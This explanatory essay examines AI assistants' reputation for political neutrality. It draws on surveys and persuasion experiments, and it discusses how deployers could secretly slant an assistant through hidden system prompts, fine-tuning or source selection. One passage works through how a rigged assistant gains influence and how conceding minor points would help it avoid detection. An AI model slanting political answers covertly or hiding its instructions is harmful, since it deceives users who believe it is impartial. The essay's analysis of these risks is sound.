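# The reputation of AI assistants for evenhandedness as a shared resource open to exploitation

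## What the reputation is and why it might be exploited

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok political questions, and many treat the answers as coming from a neutral party. This reputation for neutrality gives an assistant influence over readers who would discount the same words in a campaign leaflet. Someone with a side to promote therefore has a reason to exploit that reputation, and a scandal over one assistant might weaken it for the others.

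In July 2026 The New York Times reported that Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, sent a photo of her ballot to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and asked whom to vote for. Claude declined. Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with strategic voting. Claude linked to voter guides and described each race. Taylor wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. The same story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *‘Who should I vote for?’*, also describes Chris Johnson, a registered Republican in Atlanta, who asked ChatGPT for the most libertarian candidate in Georgia's primary. ChatGPT named one after he told it to go by voting records. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how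 to vote* (2026) reports that other voters did much the same that autumn.

Nobody deceived Taylor, because she chose the slant herself. But if a mayoral campaign had built the app and secretly told the assistant to favour its candidate, she could have seen identical advice and had no way to tell that the campaign had slanted it.

### Being neutral, seeming neutral and deserving trust

Evenhandedness means treating opposed political positions by the same standards of accuracy, depth and respect. It shows in how an assistant answers, so outsiders can test for it by comparing answers. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives a simple example of failure, in which a model defends one position at length but gives the opposite one a single sentence.

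Anthropic had Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 grade pairs of answers for evenhandedness, and the two models disagreed. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was pleasant and neutral but only said the issue was complex, without doing what the user had asked. Claude failed such pairs. The companies' written standards also differ. Anthropic asks for equal depth, while OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, asks for attention in proportion to how widely people accept a view and how well the evidence supports it. These rules conflict whenever one side is much smaller or has much weaker evidence. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that full neutrality is unattainable and not always desirable, but that developers can approximate it in single answers,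 in whole systems or across the range of available systems.

Perceived neutrality is an audience's belief that a source takes no side, whether or not the belief is true. It contributes to source credibility, which is how competent and honest the audience believes the source to be. Perceived neutrality becomes a reputation when the belief is widespread and people hold it before they read a particular answer. Robert Siebelink, a Californian with 61 candidates for governor on his ballot, told the Times that using Claude was like having coffee with a political expert who had read all the research.

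*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines neutrality by how much two groups who disagree on a question approve of an answer, with each group's average approval scored from 0 to 1. It first excludes any answer that could gain approval in one group without losing any in the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier, and the neutral answer is the one on it with the smallest gap between the two groups' scores. If both groups rate a refusal at 0.4 and a fuller answer at 0.7, the refusal is excluded even though its gap is zero. When 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 issues, those with a short paragraph for each side met this definition most often.

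The definition is very useful because anyone can test it with a survey. But since it measures how readers react, two groups can both approve of an answer that reinforces a mistaken belief they share. Stray and colleagues consider only disputes over values, such as whether to tax carbon, and leave out questions of fact, where that danger would be greatest.

People may trust a slanted assistant or distrust a fair one, so a fall in trust is a loss only if the trust was deserved. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its model to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy" across the political spectrum, so it must both be fair and be seen as fair. They also want people's trust in AI to depend on whether it is warranted, as when someone relies on an encyclopedia with good reason to expect accuracy. *From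 tools to thieves* (2025) notes that too little trust leaves people without useful help and too much leads them to over-rely on AI.

### How one model becomes many products

An assistant runs on a trained language model, called the underlying model. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own assistants on their models and also sell access through a developer interface, which lets another organisation's software send text to the model and receive text back. Each product made this way is a deployment, and the company, campaign or group that runs it is the deployer. An app with a campaign's name and colours may therefore run on the same model as ChatGPT. A partisan deployment is one that its deployer has set up, openly or not, to favour a party, candidate or political side.

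The easiest way to change how a deployed model behaves is through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that users do not normally see. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, with its own rules at the top, then the developer's, then the user's. It treats objectivity as a default that developers and users may override. In one of its examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. The correct reply is "No", followed by an argument. Saying that it has no opinion but can present several perspectives would violate OpenAI's rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction.

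OpenAI's usage policies forbid some forms of intentional deception, and the company holds ChatGPT to a stricter rule than products that others build. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits OpenAI never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products. Similarly, Anthropic lets deployers switch off Claude's habit of giving balanced perspectives, for instance to produce one-sided material for debate practice, but its usage policy bans deceptive political campaigns.

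The two companies differ on what a suspicious user can find out. If Claude has a confidential system prompt and a user asks about it, Askell and colleagues want Claude to admit that the prompt exists without revealing its contents. Under OpenAI's rules of October 2025, the model should by default neither confirm nor deny that confidential instructions exist. It also should not silently apply a developer's instructions in a way that misleads the user, unless the developer has explicitly marked them as confidential.

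A deployer can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on examples the deployer chooses. This puts the slant in the model's parameters, so there is no instruction that a user could get the model to reveal. If the developer has released the model for download, the deployer can do this on its own machines.

Retrieval is the step in which an assistant searches for sources before it answers. It matters a great deal in elections because a model's training stops at a fixed date, and candidates keep announcing their campaigns after that. In Anthropic's tests, two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the US midterms. Whoever picks the sources can bias the answer without changing the model. Political operatives told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that assistants already draw on different material, with Gemini relying more heavily on YouTube and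 Grok on the social network X.

Complaints about Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, have involved both its system prompt and its sources. A July 2026 opinion article in The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, cites an edit to the prompt that told Grok not to name Musk as a top spreader of misinformation, and a later version of Grok that searched Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI both built the model and ran the product, so suspicion of a hidden slant can fall on developers as well as outside customers.

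A neutral product can depend on its training and system prompt as much as a partisan one. Anthropic trains Claude to be evenhanded and reinforces this with explicit instructions on political neutrality in Claude.ai's system prompt. Developers who use the model through the API write their own system prompts, so Claude's evenhandedness on Claude.ai is only partial evidence of how other products running on the same model behave.

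### The argument in five premises

The argument below is a reconstruction. Stray and colleagues come closest to stating it. They argue that neutrality exists to maintain legitimacy and trust on both sides of a conflict, and they call having several widely used, broadly trusted AI models "an essential public good". But they write about how to define and measure neutrality, and the steps about who gains and who loses go beyond that.

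1. Many people treat AI assistants as politically neutral.
2. That belief makes an assistant's answers more persuasive than the same words from a source with a known side.
3. The belief attaches partly to assistants in general, so everyone who builds or uses them has a share in it.
4. A partisan deployer can take the gain from exploiting the belief while others bear part of the cost.
5. The belief is accurate enough to be worth keeping.

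Therefore the reputation needs protection.

The kinds of questions people ask AI assistants suggest that they think assistants are neutral. States United's *AI and Elections* observes that Americans now ask AI questions they once took to a librarian or an election office, where they expect no politics. The companies encourage this belief, and officials at several told NOTUS that they design their models to be neutral. Wide use is weaker evidence. About half of American adults report using chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited by McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, but a person can use a tool and still think it slanted. Even if people do believe assistants are neutral, that may not be why assistants change minds, since they might persuade simply by explaining things well.

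Because the belief is said to be shared, exploiting it is a common problem and not just one for individual brands. A group has a collective reputation because its audience cannot, or does not, tell its members apart. If Taylor had learned that a campaign was secretly behind her app, she might have trusted only that app less, and only its owner would have suffered for the misconduct. Or she might have trusted Claude and ChatGPT less as well. Spillover is this kind of change in trust in one assistant, caused by what another did or was accused of. If it accumulates, the result is depletion, in which perceived neutrality falls and every assistant that relied on it has less to draw on.

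A campaign has little incentive to protect the public's trust in chatbots because it closes down after election day, whereas a company that sells an assistant needs that trust for as long as it is in business. OpenAI defends the latitude it gives developers partly by arguing that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will do worse in an open market. That is plausible for restrictions that users run into, but much less so for a slant they never notice.

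Whether depletion is bad depends on whether the belief is accurate. If assistants already favour one side, people who stop believing in their neutrality have learned something true, and a campaign to restore their faith would mislead them. There is evidence that assistants do favour one side. In the study by Stray and colleagues, the default answers of four of the five models leaned liberal.

The reputation might not be worth protecting even if it is accurate. Stray and colleagues prefer one information source that everyone trusts to several that rival groups trust separately. But they accept that there are good arguments for AI built for advocacy, and they note from research on conflict resolution that a mediator with open ties to one side sometimes succeeds. Readers who prefer openly partisan sources to ones that claim neutrality will see less reason to protect the reputation. The conclusion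 also assumes that protecting it prevents enough harm to outweigh the drawbacks, which none of the five premises establishes.

### Use, damage through use, and damage by accusation

Someone can exploit the reputation for partisan ends without damaging it. If an assistant is secretly deployed to favor one side and nobody finds out, it gains influence because its users believe it is neutral, and they go on believing it. Surveys of trust would not detect this, so steady trust is no evidence that exploitation is rare.

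Exploiting the reputation starts to damage it when people find out, but the damage doesn't require much concealment. An openly partisan assistant gains little from the belief that assistants are neutral, since its users know where it stands, yet it may lead the public to think that any assistant can be used to serve someone's interests. How much a deployer gains from the reputation therefore doesn't determine how much the deployer harms it.

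An accusation of bias can damage an AI assistant's reputation even if no one has used the assistant for partisan ends. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, while the company maintained that it had trained Claude for even-handedness since early 2024 (Fortune, 2025). The article in The New Republic traces such charges to an older tradition, citing Republican Party chairman Rich Bond, who in 1992 compared complaints about the liberal media to the way coaches "work the refs" in the hope of kinder calls later. On this account, the accuser wants concessions, and a company that changes its assistant's answers under pressure gives some of the assistant's influence to people who never had to build one. The article's author opposes the Trump administration but concedes that most chatbots do lean left on the available measures. An accusation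 can be both strategic and true, and if it is true, the trust it destroys was undeserved.

Readers who see only the accusation cannot easily tell whether it is fair. For example, someone could post only the advice on the mayoral race from Taylor's conversation, which would show Claude telling a voter to back Bass to stop a Republican. The post would leave out that Claude had first refused and that Taylor had asked for progressive sources.

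## What surveys and use show about trust in assistants

Pollsters often ask people whether they trust AI, but seldom whether they think it takes sides. The first premise, that many people treat assistants as politically neutral, is therefore harder to test than the number of polls suggests.

People who say they trust an assistant may believe that its answers are accurate, that it means well by them, that it is politically neutral, or only that it is less biased than their other sources. Someone can hold any one of these beliefs without the others. A campaign's website may list polling hours correctly and still favour its own candidate, and a voter who thinks ChatGPT leans left may also think it leans less than cable news. An assistant could gain some influence by seeming less biased than cable news, even among people who don't consider it neutral.

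### Whether the answers are accurate

The largest of these surveys comes from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. Its yearly Digital News Report (Reuters Institute, 2026) draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. One chapter, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026), reports that 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among everyone else.

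Those two figures average to 20% only if about one in ten respondents is a user. That matches the 10% who get news from a chatbot each week, so the 44% almost certainly describes people who already use chatbots for news, not all chatbot users. Even in this self-selected group, fewer than half trust what they read.

In markets where more people trust chatbots for news, people also use them more, and the link is stronger than it is for social media. The institute attributes this difference to people choosing to ask a chatbot for news, whereas they often see news on social media by accident. Trust could also grow with use, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

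The Reuters figures don't show what respondents meant by trust, but other pollsters have asked about accuracy directly. In 2024 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) and USAFacts found that about two-thirds of US adults were not very or not at all confident that AI tools give reliable and factual information. Fortune (2024) quotes one of these adults, Jim Duggan, a conservative in Alabama who used ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would never ask a chatbot about the presidential election.

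*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Haner 2026), reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. But people can find a source useful while knowing that it makes mistakes. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center 2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 28% of all adults said chatbots make them better informed, while 5% said chatbots make them less informed. Since about half of adults use chatbots, the 28% amounts to more than half of users.

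### Whether assistants mean well

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that has run seven rounds of surveys called Global Dialogues, found a much higher figure. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Read literally, this means that 58% compared the two and said they trusted chatbots more.

That reading is probably wrong. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes separate ratings, in which people said how much they trusted chatbots to act in their best interests and then rated faith and community leaders in the same way. CIP compared the totals afterwards. One question did compare AI with elected representatives, but it was about whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf. The 58% is most likely the share who trusted chatbots, reported beside a lower share who trusted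 their representatives. That fits CIP's index, which puts trust in chatbots at 55%.

Separate trust ratings don't show how many people prefer one source to the other. If 58% of a sample trust chatbots and 30% trust politicians, the share who trust chatbots but not politicians could be anywhere from 28% to 58%, depending on how many people trust both.

The sample is also a reason for caution. Four rounds between March and August 2025 had about 1,000 participants each, and more than 6,000 people in 70 countries took part overall. CIP calls its samples representative of the globe. But participants answered through an AI-enabled interface, and they were unusually heavy users of AI, with 67% saying they used it for emotional support at least once a month. In Pew's February survey, only 10% of US adults said they ever used a chatbot for that. Some of the gap must come from differences between countries,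 but CIP's participants do not resemble the American public.

Trust in ChatGPT differs greatly between countries. The polling company Morning Consult asks people in 28 countries whether they trust ChatGPT to do the right thing, then subtracts the share who distrust it from the share who trust it. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives net scores of 80 in Nigeria and 73 in India, against 18 in the United States, 11 in the United Kingdom and 3 in Canada. A worldwide average therefore depends heavily on which countries the respondents come from.

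Within a single country, reported trust varies with the wording of the question. On May 6, 2026, Morning Consult asked 1,048 US adults, "In general, how much do you trust AI, if at all?" Thirty-six percent answered "not at all", up from 27% the previous August. Another 27% trusted AI "a little", and Laughlin counts both groups as distrusting it, for a total of 63%. Yet more Americans trust ChatGPT than distrust it. The word "AI" may bring to mind job losses and deepfakes as well as chatbots, and the question about ChatGPT also let people say they had no opinion.

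People also trust AI assistants more than the companies behind them. CIP found that 55% trusted chatbots but about 34% trusted AI companies. In Pew's February survey, 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. This gap would help anyone who wanted to slant an assistant quietly, because people who judge an assistant separately from its owner would be less likely to ask who runs it.

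### Whether assistants take sides

The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) includes the survey question that comes closest to measuring perceived neutrality. For this American news service, Noble Predictive Insights asked 2,585 people from June 1 to 4 how much they trusted AI to provide accurate and unbiased information. Among voters, 57% said "not very much" or "not at all".

The question combines accuracy and lack of bias, so someone who thinks AI is fair but often wrong would give the same answer as someone who thinks it is well informed but partisan. The result suggests that at most 43% of voters trust AI to be both accurate and unbiased, but it puts no upper limit on the share who think AI is unbiased.

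Morning Consult asked respondents which of 16 favourable and 16 unfavourable statements about AI companies they agreed with. The statements covered misinformation, jobs, privacy, electricity and the end of human civilisation, but none mentioned political bias, so the answers don't show whether people think the companies are politically biased.

Party differences are another reason not to treat general trust as a measure of perceived neutrality. Morning Consult found that average net trust in ten AI brands in March and April 2026 was 19 among Republicans and 11 among Democrats. If trust mainly reflected perceived neutrality, Republicans should trust assistants less than Democrats do, because most of the models that Stray and colleagues tested leaned liberal by default. Republicans may not have noticed a slant, or they may have noticed it and cared more about something else.

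Pollsters have done little to compare assistants with other political sources. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,892 registered voters that the firm Change Research conducted from May 5 to 10. It asked which was more accurate about political candidates, AI tools or the candidates themselves. The candidates were chosen by 36% and AI tools by 14%, while 14% rated the two as equally accurate and 36% thought neither was accurate.

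This result is some evidence against the view that assistants benefit from seeming neutral, because no source is more obviously partisan than a candidate. But the question was about accuracy, and candidates are in some ways the best authorities on their own proposals. A voter could reasonably prefer the candidate's website for a list of policies and ChatGPT for an opinion on whether those policies would work.

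Distrust of the parties might still push people towards assistants. AP-NORC (2026) reported in September that 53% of US adults think the Republican Party's campaign messages are rarely or never based on facts, and 47% think so of the Democratic Party's. This leaves room for a source people consider fairer, though the answers don't show that people think assistants are that source.

There is certainly demand for impartial news. In the Reuters Institute's *Can public demand for impartial news survive platforms and polarisation?*, 45% of respondents prefer news from sources without a particular point of view, 22% prefer sources that share their view, and 15% prefer sources that challenge it. In 24 of the markets surveyed, at least half of the public prefer sources with no point of view. Most people who want impartial news for themselves also think others should mainly get it. The institute warns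 that these are stated preferences and that some of the same people rely on opinionated outlets. The survey asked about news in general, so it shows why a reputation for neutrality would be valuable but not that assistants have one.

These surveys measure beliefs about accuracy several times, and CIP and Morning Consult measure beliefs about good intentions. Only The Center Square's combined question covers perceived neutrality. None of the surveys measures whether people think assistants are less biased than other sources, and the closest substitute is Change Research's comparison of accuracy. Studies in which people rate particular answers for slant don't measure this reputation either, because it consists of what people expect before they read an answer.

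### How many people ask about politics

Few polls ask about neutrality, and it is hard to infer from use because estimates of political use vary widely. Pew's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) puts political use at 8% of US adults, while Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) implies 44%. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an earlier British figure.

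| Survey | Respondents | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Green | 5,273 US adults, October 12–18, 2026 | Using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* | 1,892 US registered voters, May 5–10, 2026 | Being very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| Verasight | 1,000 US adults, March 6–16, 2026 | Giving any reason for using chatbots to learn about politics | 44% |
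| AISI | 2,499 UK adults, around the 2024 general election | Seeking information directly relevant to their vote | 13% of eligible voters |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the pollsters counted. Pew asked about a single set of elections a few weeks before the vote, while Change Research asked about intentions six months ahead. Verasight asked about politics in general, so anyone who had ever checked a single rumour could be counted.

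Verasight's wording probably raised its figure further, so the 44% is best treated as an upper limit. The survey asked people why they used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, with "I never use chatbots" for this purpose as one possible answer. A question that assumes people do something makes it easier for them to say they do. Only 49% of adults use chatbots at all, so 44% would mean that about nine in ten users ask about politics. In October, only 15% of chatbot users told Pew they were using them for election information.

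Some confusion comes from mixing up percentages of all adults with percentages of chatbot users. Pew's 8% of adults and 15% of chatbot users are the same people. In Pew's data, about 42% of all adults search for information with chatbots, which is about 86% of users, but NPR reported the 42% as a share of users.

*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the October survey, says that 76% of these users looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked the accuracy of things they had heard or read elsewhere. Fewer, 40%, were interested in suggestions about how to choose a candidate, which is about 3% of all U.S. adults, or several million people. These figures for election users are based on 427 respondents and have a margin of error of 5.7 points.

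Many more people are uneasy about taking advice on how to vote. In Verasight's survey, 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate in the midterms, including majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents.

People who do ask don't necessarily think the assistant is neutral. NPR describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from Donald Trump's movement, and he told ChatGPT so before discussing the Senate race with it. He called ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser" that goes along with whichever way the user leans.

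Trends in use are an equally poor guide to trust. Morning Consult found that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust in AI brands also rose at first, but it peaked at about 12 in October 2025 and fell to 8.5 by April 2026, while use kept growing.

Many people also read AI answers they did not ask for. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. In the Change Research poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, four times the share who expected to use a chatbot. These figures are not evidence of trust, because someone who reads a summary above the search results has not chosen an assistant. But they mean that a slanted answer could reach far more people than the surveys of chatbot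 use suggest.

### Asking Grok to settle arguments

Most conversations with assistants are private, but on X anyone can tag Grok in a public thread and get a public reply. This lets researchers see what people ask an assistant to do in the middle of an argument.

Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, collected 41,735 English-language exchanges with Grok between August 15 and November 17, 2025. They read a sample to identify the roles users gave Grok, and had Google's Gemini model assign one role to each exchange. The most common role, at 35%, was a general source of information. In 11% of exchanges, users treated Grok as a "truth arbiter" and asked it to rule on a disputed claim, such as whether a rumour about a politician was true. In 19%, users enlisted Grok to support their side, and in 12% it was an opponent that disagreed with them.

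Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 requests in many languages from March to May 2025. They classified 18% as attempts to verify a claim and another 13% as debate, which includes questions such as "Who is right?" and requests for supporting arguments. Politics was a topic in 38% of exchanges. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads, so people mostly asked Grok to respond to something someone else had posted.

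Users therefore treat Grok as a judge or fact-checker in a tenth to a fifth of requests, depending on the definition. They look for an ally more often than for a judge, but they can still see Grok as neutral, since citing it in an argument makes sense mainly if other readers will give its answer some weight. Some users in the study by Mei and colleagues quoted Grok's earlier posts as evidence. Others led it towards the answer they wanted. One asked Grok to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked how it applied to the people named in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book.

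People may also ask Grok to check claims for reasons other than trust. It is free, fast and already in the thread, and asking it "is this true?" can be a way of expressing doubt in public. Many users may ask only rarely. Bobek and colleagues found that 77% of users in their data asked Grok only once, although a sample can easily include just one of a regular user's requests. Many of the replies reach few people. Mei and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies in their data had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, while the posts that started the threads had a median of about 39,000.

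In about 5% of exchanges, users rejected Grok's authority and treated it as a stooge. Some called it a tool of Elon Musk, and others said that left-wing ideology or the mainstream media had captured it. Of the exchanges that included criticism of Grok, 78% also included a debate with it. Users may therefore trust Grok to settle disputes until its answers go against them, though people who already distrusted it may also have started the debates.

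Grok is unusual because its owner is an active political figure and only 8% of US adults use it, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. But people also ask other assistants to act as judges. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 33% of people who use chatbots for news have asked one to assess how reliable a news source is. This use ranks especially high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. These users may not think the chatbot is neutral, but they seem to trust it more than their newspapers to judge how reliable those newspapers are.

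## Why a source believed to be neutral persuades more

People's belief that assistants are neutral matters politically only if it makes the assistants' answers more persuasive. The argument's second premise is that it does. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied the more general question of how much a message's effect depends on who people think sent it.

Some early evidence came from a US Army orientation film. Viewers who took the film for propaganda changed their opinions less than viewers who thought it was meant to inform them. But suspicious people might resist any film. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, avoided this problem by giving different readers the same article attributed to different sources.

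Students in a history course at Yale each read four short articles on current disputes, including whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some saw the submarine article credited to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy. Others saw it credited to Pravda, the Soviet newspaper, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

Across the four topics, the trusted sources produced a net change of opinion towards the article's position in 23.0% of cases, and the distrusted sources in 6.6%. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, answering 84% and 82% of quiz questions correctly. Distrust therefore made them less willing to accept an article's conclusion, even though they had taken in its content.

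The main analysis used only 61 students, and the results varied by topic. On submarines the trusted source had a 36-point advantage, but on the future of cinemas a distrusted gossip columnist did slightly better than Fortune magazine. The experiment also had no source that students neither trusted nor distrusted. Hovland and Weiss thought the difference arose mostly because distrust made readers reject what they would otherwise have accepted. If they were right, an assistant may be persuasive without a strong reputation for neutrality, as long as people have no particular reason to suspect it.

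Neutrality has much more to do with a source's honesty than with its competence, and this experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Oppenheimer knew more about atomic power than a gossip columnist knew about the cinema business, and he also had less reason than Pravda to mislead Americans about submarines.

Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving net changes of about 12% and 14%. Psychologists call this delayed rise the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss proposed that people remember a claim but gradually stop connecting it with its source. Later researchers found the effect less reliable than this study suggests, though according to *Sleeper Effects*, an encyclopedia article, a 2004 review confirmed it under certain conditions, such as when people think hard about the message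 at the time. A voter who learns that an app is partisan might therefore discount its advice that day but partly believe it by election day.

### How much a suspicious listener should believe

People are often right to discount a source, and they can calculate by how much. Suppose a voter has no idea whether a candidate's housing plan would lower rents, so she puts the chance at 50%. She asks an assistant that is right 80% of the time on such questions, and it answers yes. If she is certain that the assistant is honest, she should now put the chance at 80%.

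Now suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance that the candidate's campaign runs the assistant and has set it to always say yes. Out of 100 plans that would lower rents, she would hear yes for 85, with 25 coming from a rigged assistant and 60 from an honest one. Out of 100 plans that would not lower rents, she would hear yes for 40, with 25 coming from a rigged assistant and 15 from an honest one making a mistake. A yes would therefore be correct 85 times out of 125, or 68% of the time.

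If her suspicion is 50%, the same calculation gives 90 correct answers out of 150, or 60%. In general, if q is the probability she assigns to the assistant being rigged, her belief after hearing yes should be (0.8 + 0.2q) / (1 + q).

| Suspected chance that the assistant always says yes | Belief in the plan after a yes | Belief in the plan after a no |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 25% | 68% | 20% |
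| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 100% | 50% | She never expects to hear one |

If the campaign runs the assistant, its yes carries no information, because it would have said yes to any plan. The voter would stay at 50% if she knew this. Because she puts the chance of it at only 25%, she moves to 68%, and her reasoning is sound. The campaign gains those 18 points because she thinks its assistant is probably honest. Her suspicion also means that an honest assistant moves her 12 points less than it otherwise would.

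The last column shows why people give extra weight to statements against a speaker's interest. A rigged assistant never says no, so the voter can fully trust a no, however suspicious she was. Social psychologists have repeatedly found that people reason this way. A politician who tells environmentalists something they don't want to hear seems more trustworthy than one who agrees with them, and the message seems more valid. A partisan deployer could exploit this by having the assistant concede a few unimportant points.

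Concessions would also help the deployer avoid detection. If honest answers would favour the candidate about half the time, one favourable answer should raise the voter's suspicion from 25% to only 40%, while five on separate questions should raise it to about 91%. Someone who asks an app a single question before voting has almost no chance of noticing a slant that would be obvious after an evening of use.

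Newspaper readers seem to reason roughly this way. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, built a similar model of endorsements and tested it on surveys of about 32,000 people during the 2000 and 2004 US presidential campaigns. They used each newspaper's ownership and its readers' politics to estimate how likely it was to endorse the Democrat, then compared readers' voting intentions before and after the endorsement. The New York Times had an estimated 90% chance of endorsing Al Gore in 2000. They calculate that its endorsement won over less than 1% of its readers, while surprising endorsements in the Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times won over about 3% of theirs.

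The result is weaker in some checks, such as those that allow a separate trend over the campaign for each newspaper's readers. If the result holds, a newspaper with a known bias can't systematically help its party, because readers discount the endorsements they expected. But readers in this model know which way their newspaper leans. Readers of The New York Times have had decades to learn that, while the user of a new voting app may not know who built it.

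The arithmetic also treats the answer as a simple yes or no. An assistant usually gives reasons too, and someone who can check those reasons has less need to know who gave them. Neutrality should therefore matter most for answers that are hard to check, such as a recommendation between two candidates for local office or a summary that leaves out an inconvenient fact.

### Whether people are more persuaded by machines

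People might assume that assistants are neutral simply because they are machines. Researchers call this kind of assumption the machine heuristic. *Machine Heuristic* (2019) defines it as a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. In its experiment, 160 people making airline reservations were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one.

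Trusting a machine with a card number is different from trusting it on politics, but some people also assume that a machine's opinions are unbiased. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for health and relationship advice, reports that several respondents saw chatbots as inherently free of bias towards any one human position.

In most tests, people aren't more persuaded when they learn that a message came from AI. This is evidence against the idea that assuming AI is neutral makes its messages more persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) compared messages about four policy proposals that carried an AI label, a human label or no label, and found no significant difference in how persuasive they were.

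Conversations give a similar result. *Artificial Influence?* (Goel, Bergeron and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief, using ChatGPT to argue against such beliefs. Some participants thought they were talking to ChatGPT, some to an expert, and some to another survey respondent who disagreed with them. The ChatGPT label reduced participants' certainty no more than the respondent label did, and only the expert label made a significant difference. ChatGPT had no more effect on people who considered AI objective than on others, which is direct evidence against the premise.

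Still, a fellow respondent has no employer or campaign to serve, so participants may have thought the respondent and the assistant equally free of an agenda. Testing whether seeming neutral makes a source more persuasive requires comparing an assistant that seems neutral with one whose side participants know.

### Telling people that ChatGPT favours the other party

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports the most direct test. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that contradict the consensus among academic economists, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) in a three-round conversation. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view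 as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

Before the conversation, the researchers randomly put each participant in one of four groups:

- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- The general-warning group read that AI systems may have some bias, that companies work to reduce it, and that no system is perfectly neutral.
- The light-warning group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Republicans read about progressive websites and mainstream media, and Democrats about cable news, X and conservative websites.
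- The strong-warning group read a similar text with true facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Joe Biden's re-election, and they saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photo of him with Trump.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale in the control group, 0.93 after the light warning and 0.86 after the strong one. The light warning reduced persuasion by 23% (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%) and the strong warning by 28% (16% to 40%). In the control group, 34.4% of people gave up the belief completely, compared with 22.1% after the strong warning. The general warning had no detectable effect.

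DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that people might stop listening to a source they thought biased. To test this, they had another AI model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative or more dismissive. People who read the strong warning wrote more and argued back more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. They were also less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions in future.

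The warnings still reduced persuasion when DiGiuseppe and Robison accounted for whether the mistaken belief matched the participant's party. This doesn't quite match the calculating voter in the example above. A Republican who supports rent control and has just read that ChatGPT leans left should give extra weight to ChatGPT's argument against rent control, because it goes against ChatGPT's supposed bias. People seem to have resisted an opponent in general, without working out which way the opponent's bias would point on the question.

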